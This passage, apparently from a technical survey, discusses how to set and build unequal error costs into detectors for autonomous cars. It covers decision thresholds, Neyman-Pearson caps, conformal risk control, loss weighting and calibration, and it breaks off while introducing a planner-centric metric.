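A doctor may be unable to say how many times worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy, but may know how likely cancer would have to be before a biopsy was worth doing. Vickers and Elkin built on this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which treats the threshold as evidence of how a patient weighs the two harms. It is the earlier threshold formula run backwards. For a threshold t, the cost ratio is

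C_miss / C_alarm = (1 − t) / t

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

This ratio works as an exchange rate between true and false positives, and it gives each test a single score:

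net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t)

Sensitivity is the share of cancers the test finds, specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, and prevalence is how common the cancer is. The guide's hypothetical test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of the patients have the cancer. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 patients with no needless biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone has a net benefit of zero at that threshold. Below a threshold of about 7%, doing a biopsy on everyone has the higher net benefit, so anyone that worried about cancer is better off having a biopsy without the test.

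A decision curve plots this score over a range of thresholds. Doctors and patients don't have to agree on one threshold if the same test scores best at every threshold a reasonable person might choose. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues end the range at 20%, because they think nobody should demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

Thresholds for a car are harder to name. Few people have an intuition for the difference between a 0.2% and a 0.02% chance that an object is a child, yet the first implies a cost ratio of 499 and the second a ratio of 4,999. The method also relies on calibrated probabilities. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would not change the ranking of patients, but a man with a 40% risk would be told his risk was 4% and decline the biopsy.

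### Choosing between detectors

People may find it easier to compare two finished classifiers than to put a number on error costs. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure in which a person sees the hits, misses and false alarms of two classifiers and chooses the better one. Each round of answers halves the range of cost ratios that fit the person's choices, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision wanted. The proof allows for wrong answers only when the person considers the two classifiers nearly equally good.

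Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) first tested the procedure on real people in a small study, *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. Ten volunteers compared cancer classifiers, with the results drawn as counts out of 100 patients. The thresholds implied by their choices ranged from 0.031 to 0.359, so the most cautious volunteers treated a missed cancer as about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and the least cautious as less than twice as bad. When tested on 15 further comparisons per volunteer, the recovered ratios predicted more than 85% of the choices for nine of the ten.

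All ten volunteers knew which error was worse, but none could state the ratio with full confidence when asked directly, which is a point in favour of the method. But the volunteers were all aged 25 to 28, and half reported no knowledge of healthcare. Ali and colleagues also didn't compare the method with another, so it is unknown whether a simple guess at the ratio would have predicted the choices just as well.

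The procedure would be harder to apply to road hazards. In the study, narrowing of the threshold stopped once the remaining range was below 0.05, and a range that wide can include cost ratios of 20, 500 and 5,000. More rounds would narrow it, but the volunteer would then have to compare detectors that miss one person in 1,000 with detectors that miss two in 1,000, and a picture of 100 cases can't show that difference.

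### Limiting one error

Some designers would rather not assign costs to errors. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) notes that these costs are often hard to quantify as well as unequal. In Neyman-Pearson classification, the designer instead sets the highest acceptable rate for the more serious error, and the algorithm makes the other error as rare as it can within that limit. For example, a car might be required to miss at most 1% of pedestrians while making as few unnecessary stops as possible.

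Choosing the cut-off that misses 1% of a sample of pedestrians the network never trained on doesn't reliably keep the true miss rate below 1%, because a cut-off that just fits one sample is as likely to be too loose as too strict. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) used this method to set a 5% cap on each of 1,000 simulated data sets. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%.

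Their remedy is to build in a margin. The algorithm sorts the n held-out pedestrians by score and calculates, for a cut-off at each position in the list, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds the cap. The most cautious position is the lowest score in the list, at which the car would have braked for every one of them. Even then, the chance of exceeding a cap α can be as high as (1 − α)^n. If the designer wants that chance to be at most 5%, the smallest usable samples are:

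| Cap on misses | Held-out examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer examples, no cut-off can guarantee the cap. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the most cautious cut-off cannot guarantee it, no other can. A fleet will struggle to collect 299 examples of people lying under a car, though it can easily collect 2,995 examples of pedestrians.

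Conformal risk control extends the idea from an error rate to other kinds of loss. In the version by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, the system has a dial that makes it more cautious, and the designer chooses a limit α on the average loss. The algorithm measures the loss on n held-out cases and picks the least cautious setting for which

(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

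where B is the largest loss a single case can produce. The formula in effect adds one imaginary case that goes as badly as possible. The expected loss on the next real case is then at most α, however good or bad the underlying network is. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of growth pixels that the system misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

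That spread shows how the guarantee of conformal risk control differs from that of the Neyman-Pearson algorithm by Tong and colleagues. Conformal risk control meets the limit on average over many repetitions, so a single calibration can exceed it. The Neyman-Pearson algorithm gives 95% confidence that the one classifier the company will install stays within the limit, which is closer to what a regulator would want to know.

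Conformal risk control also needs several things to be true:

- The held-out cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have come in any order. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) concedes that practice may violate this. Taylor and colleagues' detector, tuned on clear days, broke its limit at night.
- The loss must never rise as the system becomes more cautious. Misses behave this way, but a loss that also counts false alarms does not. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to such losses if the algorithm that picks the setting is sufficiently stable.
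- The limit must be attainable. As *NL2RCtrl* (2026) explains, the most cautious setting has to satisfy it in every case. A car's most cautious setting is usually to stop, and another driver can still hit a stopped car on a fast road.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for changed conditions, but it is weak. It adds up the differences between each held-out case and the new one, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies the sum by B. If 1,000 held-out cases each differ by only 0.001, the bound rises by B and no longer rules anything out.

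If some bags look exactly like some children, there may be no cut-off that makes both misses and false alarms rare. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) therefore lets the classifier leave doubtful cases undecided and caps both error rates among the rest. On data about reoffending in the United States, an ordinary capped classifier kept one error rate near its 25% target, but the other was well above it. With indecisions allowed, both typically stayed below 25%. A car can't stay undecided for long, so it would need a safe response to doubtful cases, such as slowing down for another look.

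### A budget for a detector

Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, a group based partly at the car supplier Continental, applied error limits to object detection in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024). Their detector estimates its uncertainty about each object's class and position, and a filter discards the most uncertain detections. The costs of discarding a correct detection and keeping a false one are hard to define, so the designer sets a budget instead, such as losing at most 5% of correct detections. The algorithm then removes as many false detections as it can within that budget.

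With the 5% budget, the filter removed about 72% of false detections on KITTI, a standard set of driving images, and about 38% on the more varied BDD100K. Tightening the budget to 2% roughly halved the number removed.

A budget for lost correct detections implies a cost ratio between false detections and misses, which can be roughly estimated here. On KITTI the detector produced only about 2 false detections for every 100 correct ones. Losing 5 correct detections to remove fewer than 2 false ones makes sense only if a false detection is more than twice as bad as a miss, but for a car a miss is worse. On BDD100K the detector produced about 31 false detections per 100 correct ones, and losing the same 5% removed roughly 12 of them. That is a better trade, but still a poor one if a miss is 500 times as bad as a false detection. The two data sets also differed on the group's own test of whether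 filtering improves overall detection scores. KITTI passed only when a box had to overlap the true object by 80% to count as correct, which is stricter than usual.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest that safety rules for driving might require the filter to remove no more than 1% of correct detections. That limit covers detections of every kind together, so the lost 1% could consist largely of pedestrians in poor light. Because the filter can only remove detections, it can lower recall but never raise it.

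### One road, three specifications

A hypothetical example shows how these methods relate. On town roads, a car encounters 1,000 people and 100,000 other objects, and its detector ranks them by how strong the evidence is that each is a person.

| Evidence | People | Other objects | Probability of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Moderate | 150 | 1,000 | 13% |
| Weak | 40 | 5,000 | 0.8% |
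| None | 10 | 93,800 | 0.01% |

One designer writes a matrix with a cost of 500 for a miss and 1 for a needless stop. When the evidence is weak, driving on has an expected cost of about 4 and braking a cost of about 1, so the car brakes. With no evidence, driving on has an expected cost of about 0.05, so the car continues. A second designer has the car brake when the probability that a person is present exceeds 0.2%, which produces the same behaviour. A third allows the car to miss at most 1% of people. Braking only for strong and moderate evidence would miss 5%, so this car must also brake when the evidence is weak. All three cars miss 10 people and make 6,200 needless stops.

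The cars then move to country roads, where they encounter 100 people and, as in town, 100,000 other objects. People look just as they did in town, so the evidence is weak for 4 of the 100. It is also weak for 5,000 of the other objects, so an object with weak evidence has only a 0.08% probability of being a person.

| | Brakes for | People missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, all three | Weak evidence or better | 10 of 1,000 | 6,200 |
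| Country, matrix or threshold | Moderate evidence or better | 5 of 100 | 1,200 |
| Country, cap | Weak evidence or better | 1 of 100 | 6,200 |

The matrix and the threshold fix the exchange rate between needless stops and misses, so the miss rate rises from 1% in town to 5% in the country. The cap fixes the miss rate, so the exchange rate changes instead. In town, braking for weak evidence causes 5,000 needless stops and avoids 40 misses, or 125 stops per miss avoided. In the country, the same number of stops avoids only 4 misses, or 1,250 stops per miss avoided. A designer willing to accept 500 stops per miss avoided would want the system to brake for weak evidence in town but not in the country.

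Someone walking along the country road could fairly object to the matrix. The car is five times as likely to fail to detect them as it is to fail to detect a pedestrian in town, purely because few other people walk on that road. A cap gives both the same protection. But the matrix provides more safety per needless stop, and needless stops on a fast road are also dangerous.

Braking decisions based on the matrix and threshold adapt to the move from town to country only if the detector's probabilities do. If the detector still reports 0.8% for weak evidence in the country, the car will brake there as it did in town. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A detector calibrated in the country would report 0.08% for weak evidence in town, and the car would fail to brake for 50 of every 1,000 people instead of 10.

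*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) makes a similar comparison. When the class that mattered most became half as common as the other, the rule that minimises total errors misclassified 25.7% of it, while a rule that capped that error at 5% did not change. But a cap also fails if something such as darkness or rain changes how the detector scores people. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) studies how to use data from one setting to set caps in another where both classes look different.

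### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car engineers already rate each hazardous event on three scales under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects how hard it would be for the driver or other people to prevent the harm.

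A table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with D the strictest. If no rating is zero, the level depends on their sum: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only normal quality control. A failure to brake for a pedestrian in town might rate S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. On a road where pedestrians are rare, exposure might drop to E2, which would lower the level to B. Like the matrix in the example above, the standard gives a rarer hazard less protection.

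The level determines how rigorously engineers must design and test the braking system, not when the car should brake. Engineers rate unwanted hard braking separately. It can also receive a high level, and the standard provides no way to weigh the two events against each other. The scales are also coarse, so a crash that kills one person gets the same rating, S3, as one that kills ten. In a car with no driver, controllability depends on what everyone else on the road can do.

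ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software fault. A network that works as designed but still misses a pedestrian falls mainly under a companion standard, ISO 21448. The ISO 26262 ratings are a good way to identify which errors deserve attention, but a designer still needs one of the other methods to set a cut-off.

### Who pays and who answers

In the biopsy example, the same patient would suffer from either a needless biopsy or a missed cancer, so his own threshold has some authority. On the road, the errors affect different people. Needless stops mostly affect passengers and put the drivers behind them at risk of a rear-end collision, while misses harm pedestrians. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking implied a weight for false alarms, although nobody wrote down a number and the woman crossing the road in Tempe had no say in what that weight should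 be.

The error costs therefore depend on whom a company asks. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) allows the respondent to be an expert, a group of experts or a population of users, and suggests that an internet company could let users' engagement decide between two classifiers. A robotaxi company that did this would learn what its passengers prefer. Passengers would notice every needless stop but almost none of the near misses, so the resulting costs might look much like the egoistic matrix.

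Very rare catastrophes are difficult for every method. With a matrix, the decision depends on a huge cost multiplied by a tiny probability, and a tenfold error in either can reverse it. Refusing to assign a finite cost doesn't help. Chan and colleagues mention a German ethics commission's principle that protecting people takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations, and note that a strict reading could forbid ever confusing a human with another object. In a matrix, that is an infinite cost, so any probability above zero that a human is present would make the car brake, and it would never move.

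For limits on expected loss, the problem is instead a shortage of data. If the loss on a single case can reach 500 and the designer wants an expected loss of at most 0.1, conformal risk control needs at least 4,999 held-out cases, and that number is enough only if none of them produces any loss. For hazards that no fleet has encountered often enough, a designer has to rely on simulation or on a simple rule, such as staying still when a pedestrian has disappeared in front of the car.

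Even people who have thought about the question disagree, and the average of their answers depends on which quantity we average. The mean threshold of Ali and colleagues' ten volunteers is about 0.155, which makes a miss 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Converting each volunteer's threshold to a ratio and averaging the ratios gives 10.6, nearly twice as high.

It is often better to check first, for example with a decision curve, whether disagreement about the cost ratio affects the decision. With the two hypothetical detectors compared earlier, the better choice changes only at a ratio of about 21. People whose ratios ran from 50 to 5,000 would disagree by a factor of a hundred and still choose the same detector. If their ratios ran from 5 to 50, they would choose different detectors, and the company would have to decide whose answer counts. This literature offers no formula for making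 that decision.

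## Putting unequal costs into a classifier

Suppose a company decides that missing a child is 500 times as bad as stopping for a plastic bag. Its engineers can build that ratio into a classifier in three ways. They can increase the share of children in the training data. They can make errors on children add more to the loss, the number that training minimizes. Or they can leave the training unchanged and have the car brake at a lower predicted probability that the object is a child.

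### One ratio, three formulas

Most classifiers learn by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. For a single training example, let y be 1 for a child and 0 for a bag, and let f be the network's stated probability of a child. The cross-entropy is

−y × log f − (1 − y) × log(1 − f)

This is close to zero when the network gives the right answer a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The weighted version multiplies each term by the cost of the matching error:

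−C_miss × y × log f − C_alarm × (1 − y) × log(1 − f)

Resampling has the same effect on the average loss as weighting the examples. Engineers can repeat each child example C_miss/C_alarm times, here 500, or keep each bag example with probability C_alarm/C_miss, which discards 499 of every 500 bags. Weighting and resampling can still differ in practice. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) weights each robot failure by 1 + λc, where c is its consequence cost and λ sets how much that cost matters. For one of its models, it repeats examples instead, and it warns that some of the improvement may come from the repetition itself.

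Moving the threshold needs no change to training. As before, the car brakes when the probability of a child exceeds C_alarm/(C_alarm + C_miss), which is 1/501.

Under ideal conditions all three methods lead to the same decisions. If the true probability of a child is p and the weight is w = C_miss/C_alarm, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

f = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

The weighted network outputs 94% for an object with a 3% chance of being a child, and exactly 50% for one with a chance of 1/501. With the usual cut-off of one half, it therefore triggers braking for the same objects as an unweighted network with a cut-off of 1/501.

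Engineers who weight the training loss and also lower the cut-off correct for the same imbalance twice. If a network is trained with misses weighted 500 times as heavily as false alarms, and its cut-off is then set to 1/501, it brakes whenever the true probability exceeds about 1 in 250,000, as if a miss were 250,000 times as bad as a false alarm. This mistake is easy to make when one team trains the network and another sets the cut-off.

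Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, measured what it costs. They used nine public data sets on fraud, marketing, lost customers and credit, in which each case has its own error costs, such as the value of a transaction. Their savings score is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for giving every case the same answer, whichever answer is cheaper overall. These are the averages for their neural networks:

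| Training loss | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off from costs | Cut-off from costs, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Weighted | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Using the costs once saves about 0.4, in whichever place they enter. Using them twice is almost as bad as ignoring them.

### When a threshold is enough

The threshold rule uses the sensor data only through the probability p, so it chooses the same action for any two objects with the same p, however different they look. If a network is flexible enough to learn p for every object, and its probabilities are calibrated, weighting the loss won't improve its decisions. If the company later revises its costs, it can change the threshold without retraining the network.

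A small model may be unable to represent p everywhere, and the loss determines where it is wrong. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) gives an example in which no threshold can repair the result. Adapted to the child and the bag, the example has two measurements, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is scattered around +x₂ for a child and around −x₂ for a bag, with a spread of x₂ for both. The two objects are equally common. The probability of a child then depends on the ratio x₁/x₂, but a linear model can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, not divide one by the other.

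If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/6, and the best rule is to brake when x₁ is greater than about −0.8 × x₂. This boundary is a slanted straight line, which a linear model can represent. But unweighted training treats the two classes symmetrically and produces a model that uses only x₁. Moving that model's threshold changes the rule from "x₁ above 0" to, say, "x₁ above −0.4", which shifts the boundary sideways without tilting it. The model can learn the tilt only if training includes the costs.

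Finocchiaro and colleagues tested linear models on this example and on German credit records, also with a cost ratio of five to one. They trained each model on 500 examples and averaged the costs below over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Constructed example | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, usual cut-off | 0.412 | 0.796 |
| Unweighted, cut-off chosen by search | 0.395 | 0.685 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.364 | 0.627 |
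| Loss built from the cost matrix | 0.353 | 0.625 |

On the credit data, the threshold search gained about two-thirds as much as the best method. The gap narrowed when a four-layer network replaced the linear model. Results on two three-class tasks were mixed, and the threshold search did worse there than no search.

Weights also become a problem with more than two classes, because weighted cross-entropy has one weight for each true class, while a cost matrix has one cost for each pair of true and predicted classes. In the altruistic matrix of Chan and colleagues, labeling a person as "road" costs 1,000 and labeling a person as "building" costs 100. A single weight for "person" cannot express the difference. Finocchiaro and colleagues point out that two matrices can reduce to the same weights and still require different decisions. A trained classifier can use the whole matrix by choosing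 the label with the lowest expected cost.

### Comparisons on larger networks

*Cost-aware Pre-training for Multiclass Cost-sensitive Deep Learning* (2015) describes a 1998 comparison of four methods for putting unequal costs into neural networks. Changing the loss directly to include the costs gave the lowest cost every time. This fits the argument about limited capacity, because the networks of 1998 were tiny.

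Newer results mostly point the other way. Vanderschueren and colleagues found that, once the cut-off was right, a cost-sensitive loss helped only logistic regression, their simplest model. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compared weighting, sampling and several other cost-aware training methods with plain cross-entropy, and none was consistently better on real data. Fine-tuning the underlying network reduced costs much more than using any of those methods with that network frozen.

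Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained some networks on chest X-rays with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 and others without weighting, then converted the unweighted networks' outputs with the formula for f given above. Over five runs, the unweighted networks had a lower average weighted loss (0.749) than the networks trained to minimise that loss (0.805). The result was the same for three other lung and heart conditions and for two sets of everyday images.

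Their explanation is that heavy weights weaken the signal a network learns from. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases, the ideal output is 97.7% for a patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia and 99.3% for one with a 60% chance. These outputs are so close that learning to tell the patients apart barely lowers the loss, so training does little to teach the difference.

This argument is weaker for very low thresholds. The same weight turns probabilities of 0.5% and 2% into outputs of 33% and 67%, so it strengthens the incentive to learn where a 99-to-1 decision changes. Autor and colleagues accept that weighting could be better where the early learning is very easy. Decisions also improved less than the loss did. For pneumonia, the decision score rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but for two of the other conditions it did not change. The result does not justify ignoring costs, because unweighted networks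 did worse than weighted ones when their outputs were not converted.

*Addressing misclassification costs in machine learning through asymmetric loss functions* (Barnes and Henn, 2023), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more favourable to special losses. It concerns defects in computer chips, where passing a bad chip costs more than rejecting a good one. Barnes and Henn used public data sets as stand-ins for factory images and varied the cost ratio over orders of magnitude and the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99. Their losses build on focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability given to the right answer. This reduces the influence of examples the network already gets right. The asymmetric versions treat the two classes differently.

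For cost ratios above 64 and cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.5, asymmetric losses lowered the total cost by 15% to 40% compared with weighted cross-entropy. This reduction is useful to a factory that has to keep its cut-off in that range. But at a ratio of 64, a calibrated network should have a cut-off of about 0.015. The result doesn't show whether an asymmetric loss beats plain cross-entropy with a cut-off that matches the cost ratio.

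### Why weights can wear off

Another weakness of weights is that their effect can fade as a large network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the labels early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images labelled "dog" no longer followed the weights. For each weight, Byrd and Lipton also took a majority vote over networks with nine different random starts. On average, 82% of these votes agreed on the label of a test image. Networks that differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time.

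The reason is that these networks can classify every training image correctly. Let m₁ be the margin by which the network gets its hardest child example right, and m₂ the margin for its hardest bag. For large margins, the cross-entropy of an example is close to e^(−m). In a simple linear case, training places the boundary between the two examples where their weighted losses balance:

w × e^(−m₁) = e^(−m₂), which gives m₁ − m₂ = log w

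For a weight of 256, the two margins differ by about 5.5. Early in training, they might be 10 and 4.5, which puts the boundary more than twice as far from the child as from the bag. But training can always lower the loss further by raising both margins. Once they reach 1,000 and 994.5, the boundary is almost halfway between the two examples, where it would have been without weights. Repeating the child example 256 times fails for the same reason. Discarding examples did have a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's tests, probably because it removes some of the points that determine where the boundary goes.

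*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the fading. The fading doesn't make weights useless in practice, because engineers often stop training long before the effect fades. The language model BERT usually needs three or four passes of fine-tuning, while the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 to settle. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, also preserved some of the effect by keeping the margins small. Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of a cost ratio then depends on a setting that engineers choose for other reasons. A weight of 500 may have the effect of 500 or of 20, depending on how long training runs.

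*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses retraining only the last layer of a network on more examples than that layer has parameters, a case between small models and very large ones. Weights still matter there, but their effect depends on the ratio of parameters to examples.

### Losses designed to last

Logit adjustment adds a fixed offset to each class's raw score, or logit, instead of multiplying the loss. Researchers developed it for data with rare classes. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives two forms. One subtracts τ × log π from each score after training, where π is the class's share of the training data and τ sets the strength of the adjustment. The other adds the same term to the scores inside the loss, which makes the network learn larger margins for rare classes. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing*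 (2023) explains that the adjustment after training minimises the average error rate across classes when τ = 1 and the probabilities are correct.

Engineers can adapt the method to costs by replacing the rarity term with the logarithm of the cost ratio. Adding log 500, or about 6.2, to the child's score and choosing the higher score is the same as using a threshold of 1/501. The replacement matters because rarity does not reliably indicate danger. The snake data had 6,472 images of the most common species and five of the rarest, which gives an offset of about 7.2 between them whether or not either snake is venomous. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that the method assumes the examples of a class look alike in training and in use, which is hard to ensure with so few images.

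An offset inside the loss can fade just as a weight does, since w × e^(−m) equals e^(−(m − log w)). To last, a method has to fix the ratio of the two margins instead of their difference. The vector-scaling loss does this by multiplying each class's score by its own factor as well as adding an offset. Another option is a loss with a heavier tail, which falls more slowly as the margin grows. If the loss falls as 1/m, the balance becomes

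w / m₁² = 1 / m₂², which gives m₁/m₂ = √w

With a weight of 256, the boundary stays 16 times as far from the child as from the bag, no matter how long training continues. This calculation uses only two examples and a straight boundary, so it illustrates the idea but can't be used to predict how well such a loss would work on a street scene.

Long training can also weaken a threshold. If a network's scores run into the hundreds, an offset of 6.2 changes very few decisions. Recalibrating the network on examples it did not train on brings its scores back into line with observed frequencies, and the threshold then works as intended. Engineers can check calibration more easily than the effect of a weight, because they can compare the predicted probabilities with what happened.

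Combining these methods can again correct for the same thing twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested resampling and logit adjustment on 100 classes of images, with 100 times as many examples in the largest class as in the smallest. Resampling gave an accuracy of 45.8%, logit adjustment 47.2%, and the two together 45.0%. Using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common ones to 48.7%, from more than 62% with either method alone.

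### When the cost ratio is uncertain

All these formulas need a cost ratio, and the people who supply it may disagree or change their minds. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, replace the single ratio with a probability distribution. Each possible ratio has its own best threshold, so this is also a distribution over thresholds. If u(p) is its density at p, the expected cost has a simple slope:

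slope of the loss at p = (p − y) × u(p)

Training therefore puts the most weight on predictions near the thresholds the company is most likely to use. A uniform distribution over thresholds gives the squared error, and cross-entropy corresponds to a u(p) that rises steeply towards 0 and 1. Because the expected cost has a usable slope, engineers can train on it directly and may not need a substitute such as cross-entropy.

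Experiments suggest that a training loss need not match the costs of errors to work well, though the best choice is not necessarily cross-entropy. *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) reports tests of 63 related losses under 99 cost distributions, on six pairs of image classes. The loss that matched the cost distribution was rarely the best. The most reliable loss weighted the two errors about equally, with thresholds clustered around one half, and was among the ten best for 53% of the cost measures.

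That loss usually did better than cross-entropy, focal loss and label smoothing, but not where the costs were extremely unequal. Across nine data sets, it was significantly better only than cross-entropy, and only on two of the four standard measures. The exception for extreme costs matters for a car whose threshold is 1/501. A loss that concentrates on predictions near one half also does little to correct the network when it classifies a child as a bag with high confidence, which is the error the company most wants to prevent.

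### What weighting does to probabilities

A cost-weighted network may output 94% for an event whose actual probability is 3%. This does no harm if the output is only compared with a cut-off of one half, but a planner that compares several actions needs the actual probability. On Vanderschueren and colleagues' business data, weighting raised the neural networks' average Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, from 0.07 to 0.16. Recalibration on separate data brought it back to 0.07.

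In theory, engineers can also undo the weighting with a formula:

p = f / (f + w × (1 − f))

For f = 0.94 and w = 500, this gives 3%. But the formula assumes the weight had its full effect. If half that effect had faded during training, the correction would make the network badly underestimate the probability of a child. Recalibration on fresh data is safer because it doesn't rely on that assumption.

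Yang and Bi (2025), in *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, argue that calibration should take account of costs. Expected calibration error treats understated and overstated risks the same. Their measure multiplies each gap between stated and actual risk by a cost that depends on whether the risk was understated or overstated. In their example, a classifier sorts 100 patients into five bands of cancer risk. One band contains ten patients with an average stated risk of 45%, but 60% of them have cancer. That band contributes 0.015 to an expected calibration error of 0.0675. If understating a risk is five times as bad as overstating it, the band contributes 0.075 to a total of 0.1275 and becomes the largest source of error.

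Yang and Bi adapted two standard calibration methods to this measure and added their own, MetaCal, which resamples the data to estimate which stated probability would have the lowest cost in each case. All three generally reduced the cost of miscalibration, MetaCal most consistently. This approach suits a patient who reads the risk and decides what to do, but it suits a braking threshold less well. A car that brakes at a 0.2% risk will still brake if the stated risk is 40% and the true risk is 60%, but it will drive on if the stated risk is 0.1% and the true risk is 1%. Yet their basic measure penalizes the first error about 22 times as heavily as the second. A calibration that deliberately leans towards higher risks would also count the cost of a miss twice if the planner then applied a threshold of 1/501.

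### Similar meaning is not similar danger

Filling in a large cost matrix by hand is laborious. An easier option is to derive the costs from a tree of categories. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto et al., 2020) measures the severity of an error by the height in the tree of the smallest category that contains both the true class and the predicted one. Confusing a dog with a lorry therefore counts as a worse error than confusing two breeds of dog. One of the paper's training methods uses soft labels, which give partial credit to classes close to the true one in the tree.

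Costs based on distance in the tree can be wrong for a car. A school bus and a city bus are close in meaning, but only the school bus has flashing lights that require drivers to stop. A shallow puddle and a flooded road are both water on a road, but only the puddle is safe to drive through. A bollard and a tree trunk are far apart in most trees of meaning, but confusing them is nearly harmless because the car must avoid both. Distance in a tree is also the same both ways, whereas mistaking a person for road is far worse than mistaking road for a person.

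Soft labels also train the network to spread its probability over similar classes even when the evidence is clear, but a threshold of 0.2% works only if those small probabilities reflect real doubt. Engineers could still use a tree to draft the matrix and then correct the entries that matter for safety. The draft would need fewer corrections if the tree grouped objects by what the car must do about them, though building such a tree requires much of the same judgement as setting the costs.

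### The same pedestrian at 5 metres and at 80

Even a carefully chosen matrix has only one entry for a missed pedestrian. With the response delay and braking used earlier, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. If its detector misses a pedestrian 80 metres ahead, the car has 5.5 seconds before it must brake, and a tracker that reports ten times a second has about 55 more chances to include her. If she is 5 metres ahead, even a car travelling at 3 metres per second has only about half a second before it must brake. A weight of 500 applies equally to both misses, so much of the training may go towards detecting distant pedestrians whom the car has plenty of time to detect.

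On business data, Vanderschueren and colleagues' unweighted neural networks had a savings score of 0.35 when every case had the same cut-off, based on average costs. Setting the cut-off from each case's own costs raised the score to 0.41 without changing the training. A bank can read the size of a transaction from its records, but a car has to estimate from speed, distance and direction how much a particular miss would matter.

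## Weighing detection errors by their effect on the controller

Engineers can measure how much a missed pedestrian matters by running the planner twice on the same scene, once with her in its input and once without. The miss was harmless at that moment if the planned path is the same both times, but not if the car would have braked for her and now drives on. A penalty calculated this way varies with the situation, unlike an entry in a fixed cost matrix. Researchers have used such penalties to score and train detectors, and a related method corrects a detector's output while the car is moving.

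### Running the planner twice

The usual detection scores don't measure how errors affect the planner. Mean average precision (mAP) averages a detector's precision over recall levels and then over object categories. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), named after a public dataset of driving scenes, combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and heading. With either score, missing a distant parked car counts about as much as missing a car that is braking just ahead.

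Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score called planning KL-divergence, or PKL. They trained a neural network to act as a planner, using about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. Given a map and the boxes around nearby objects, it outputs a probability for each position the car might occupy over roughly the next four seconds. PKL compares its output for the true objects with its output for the detected ones:

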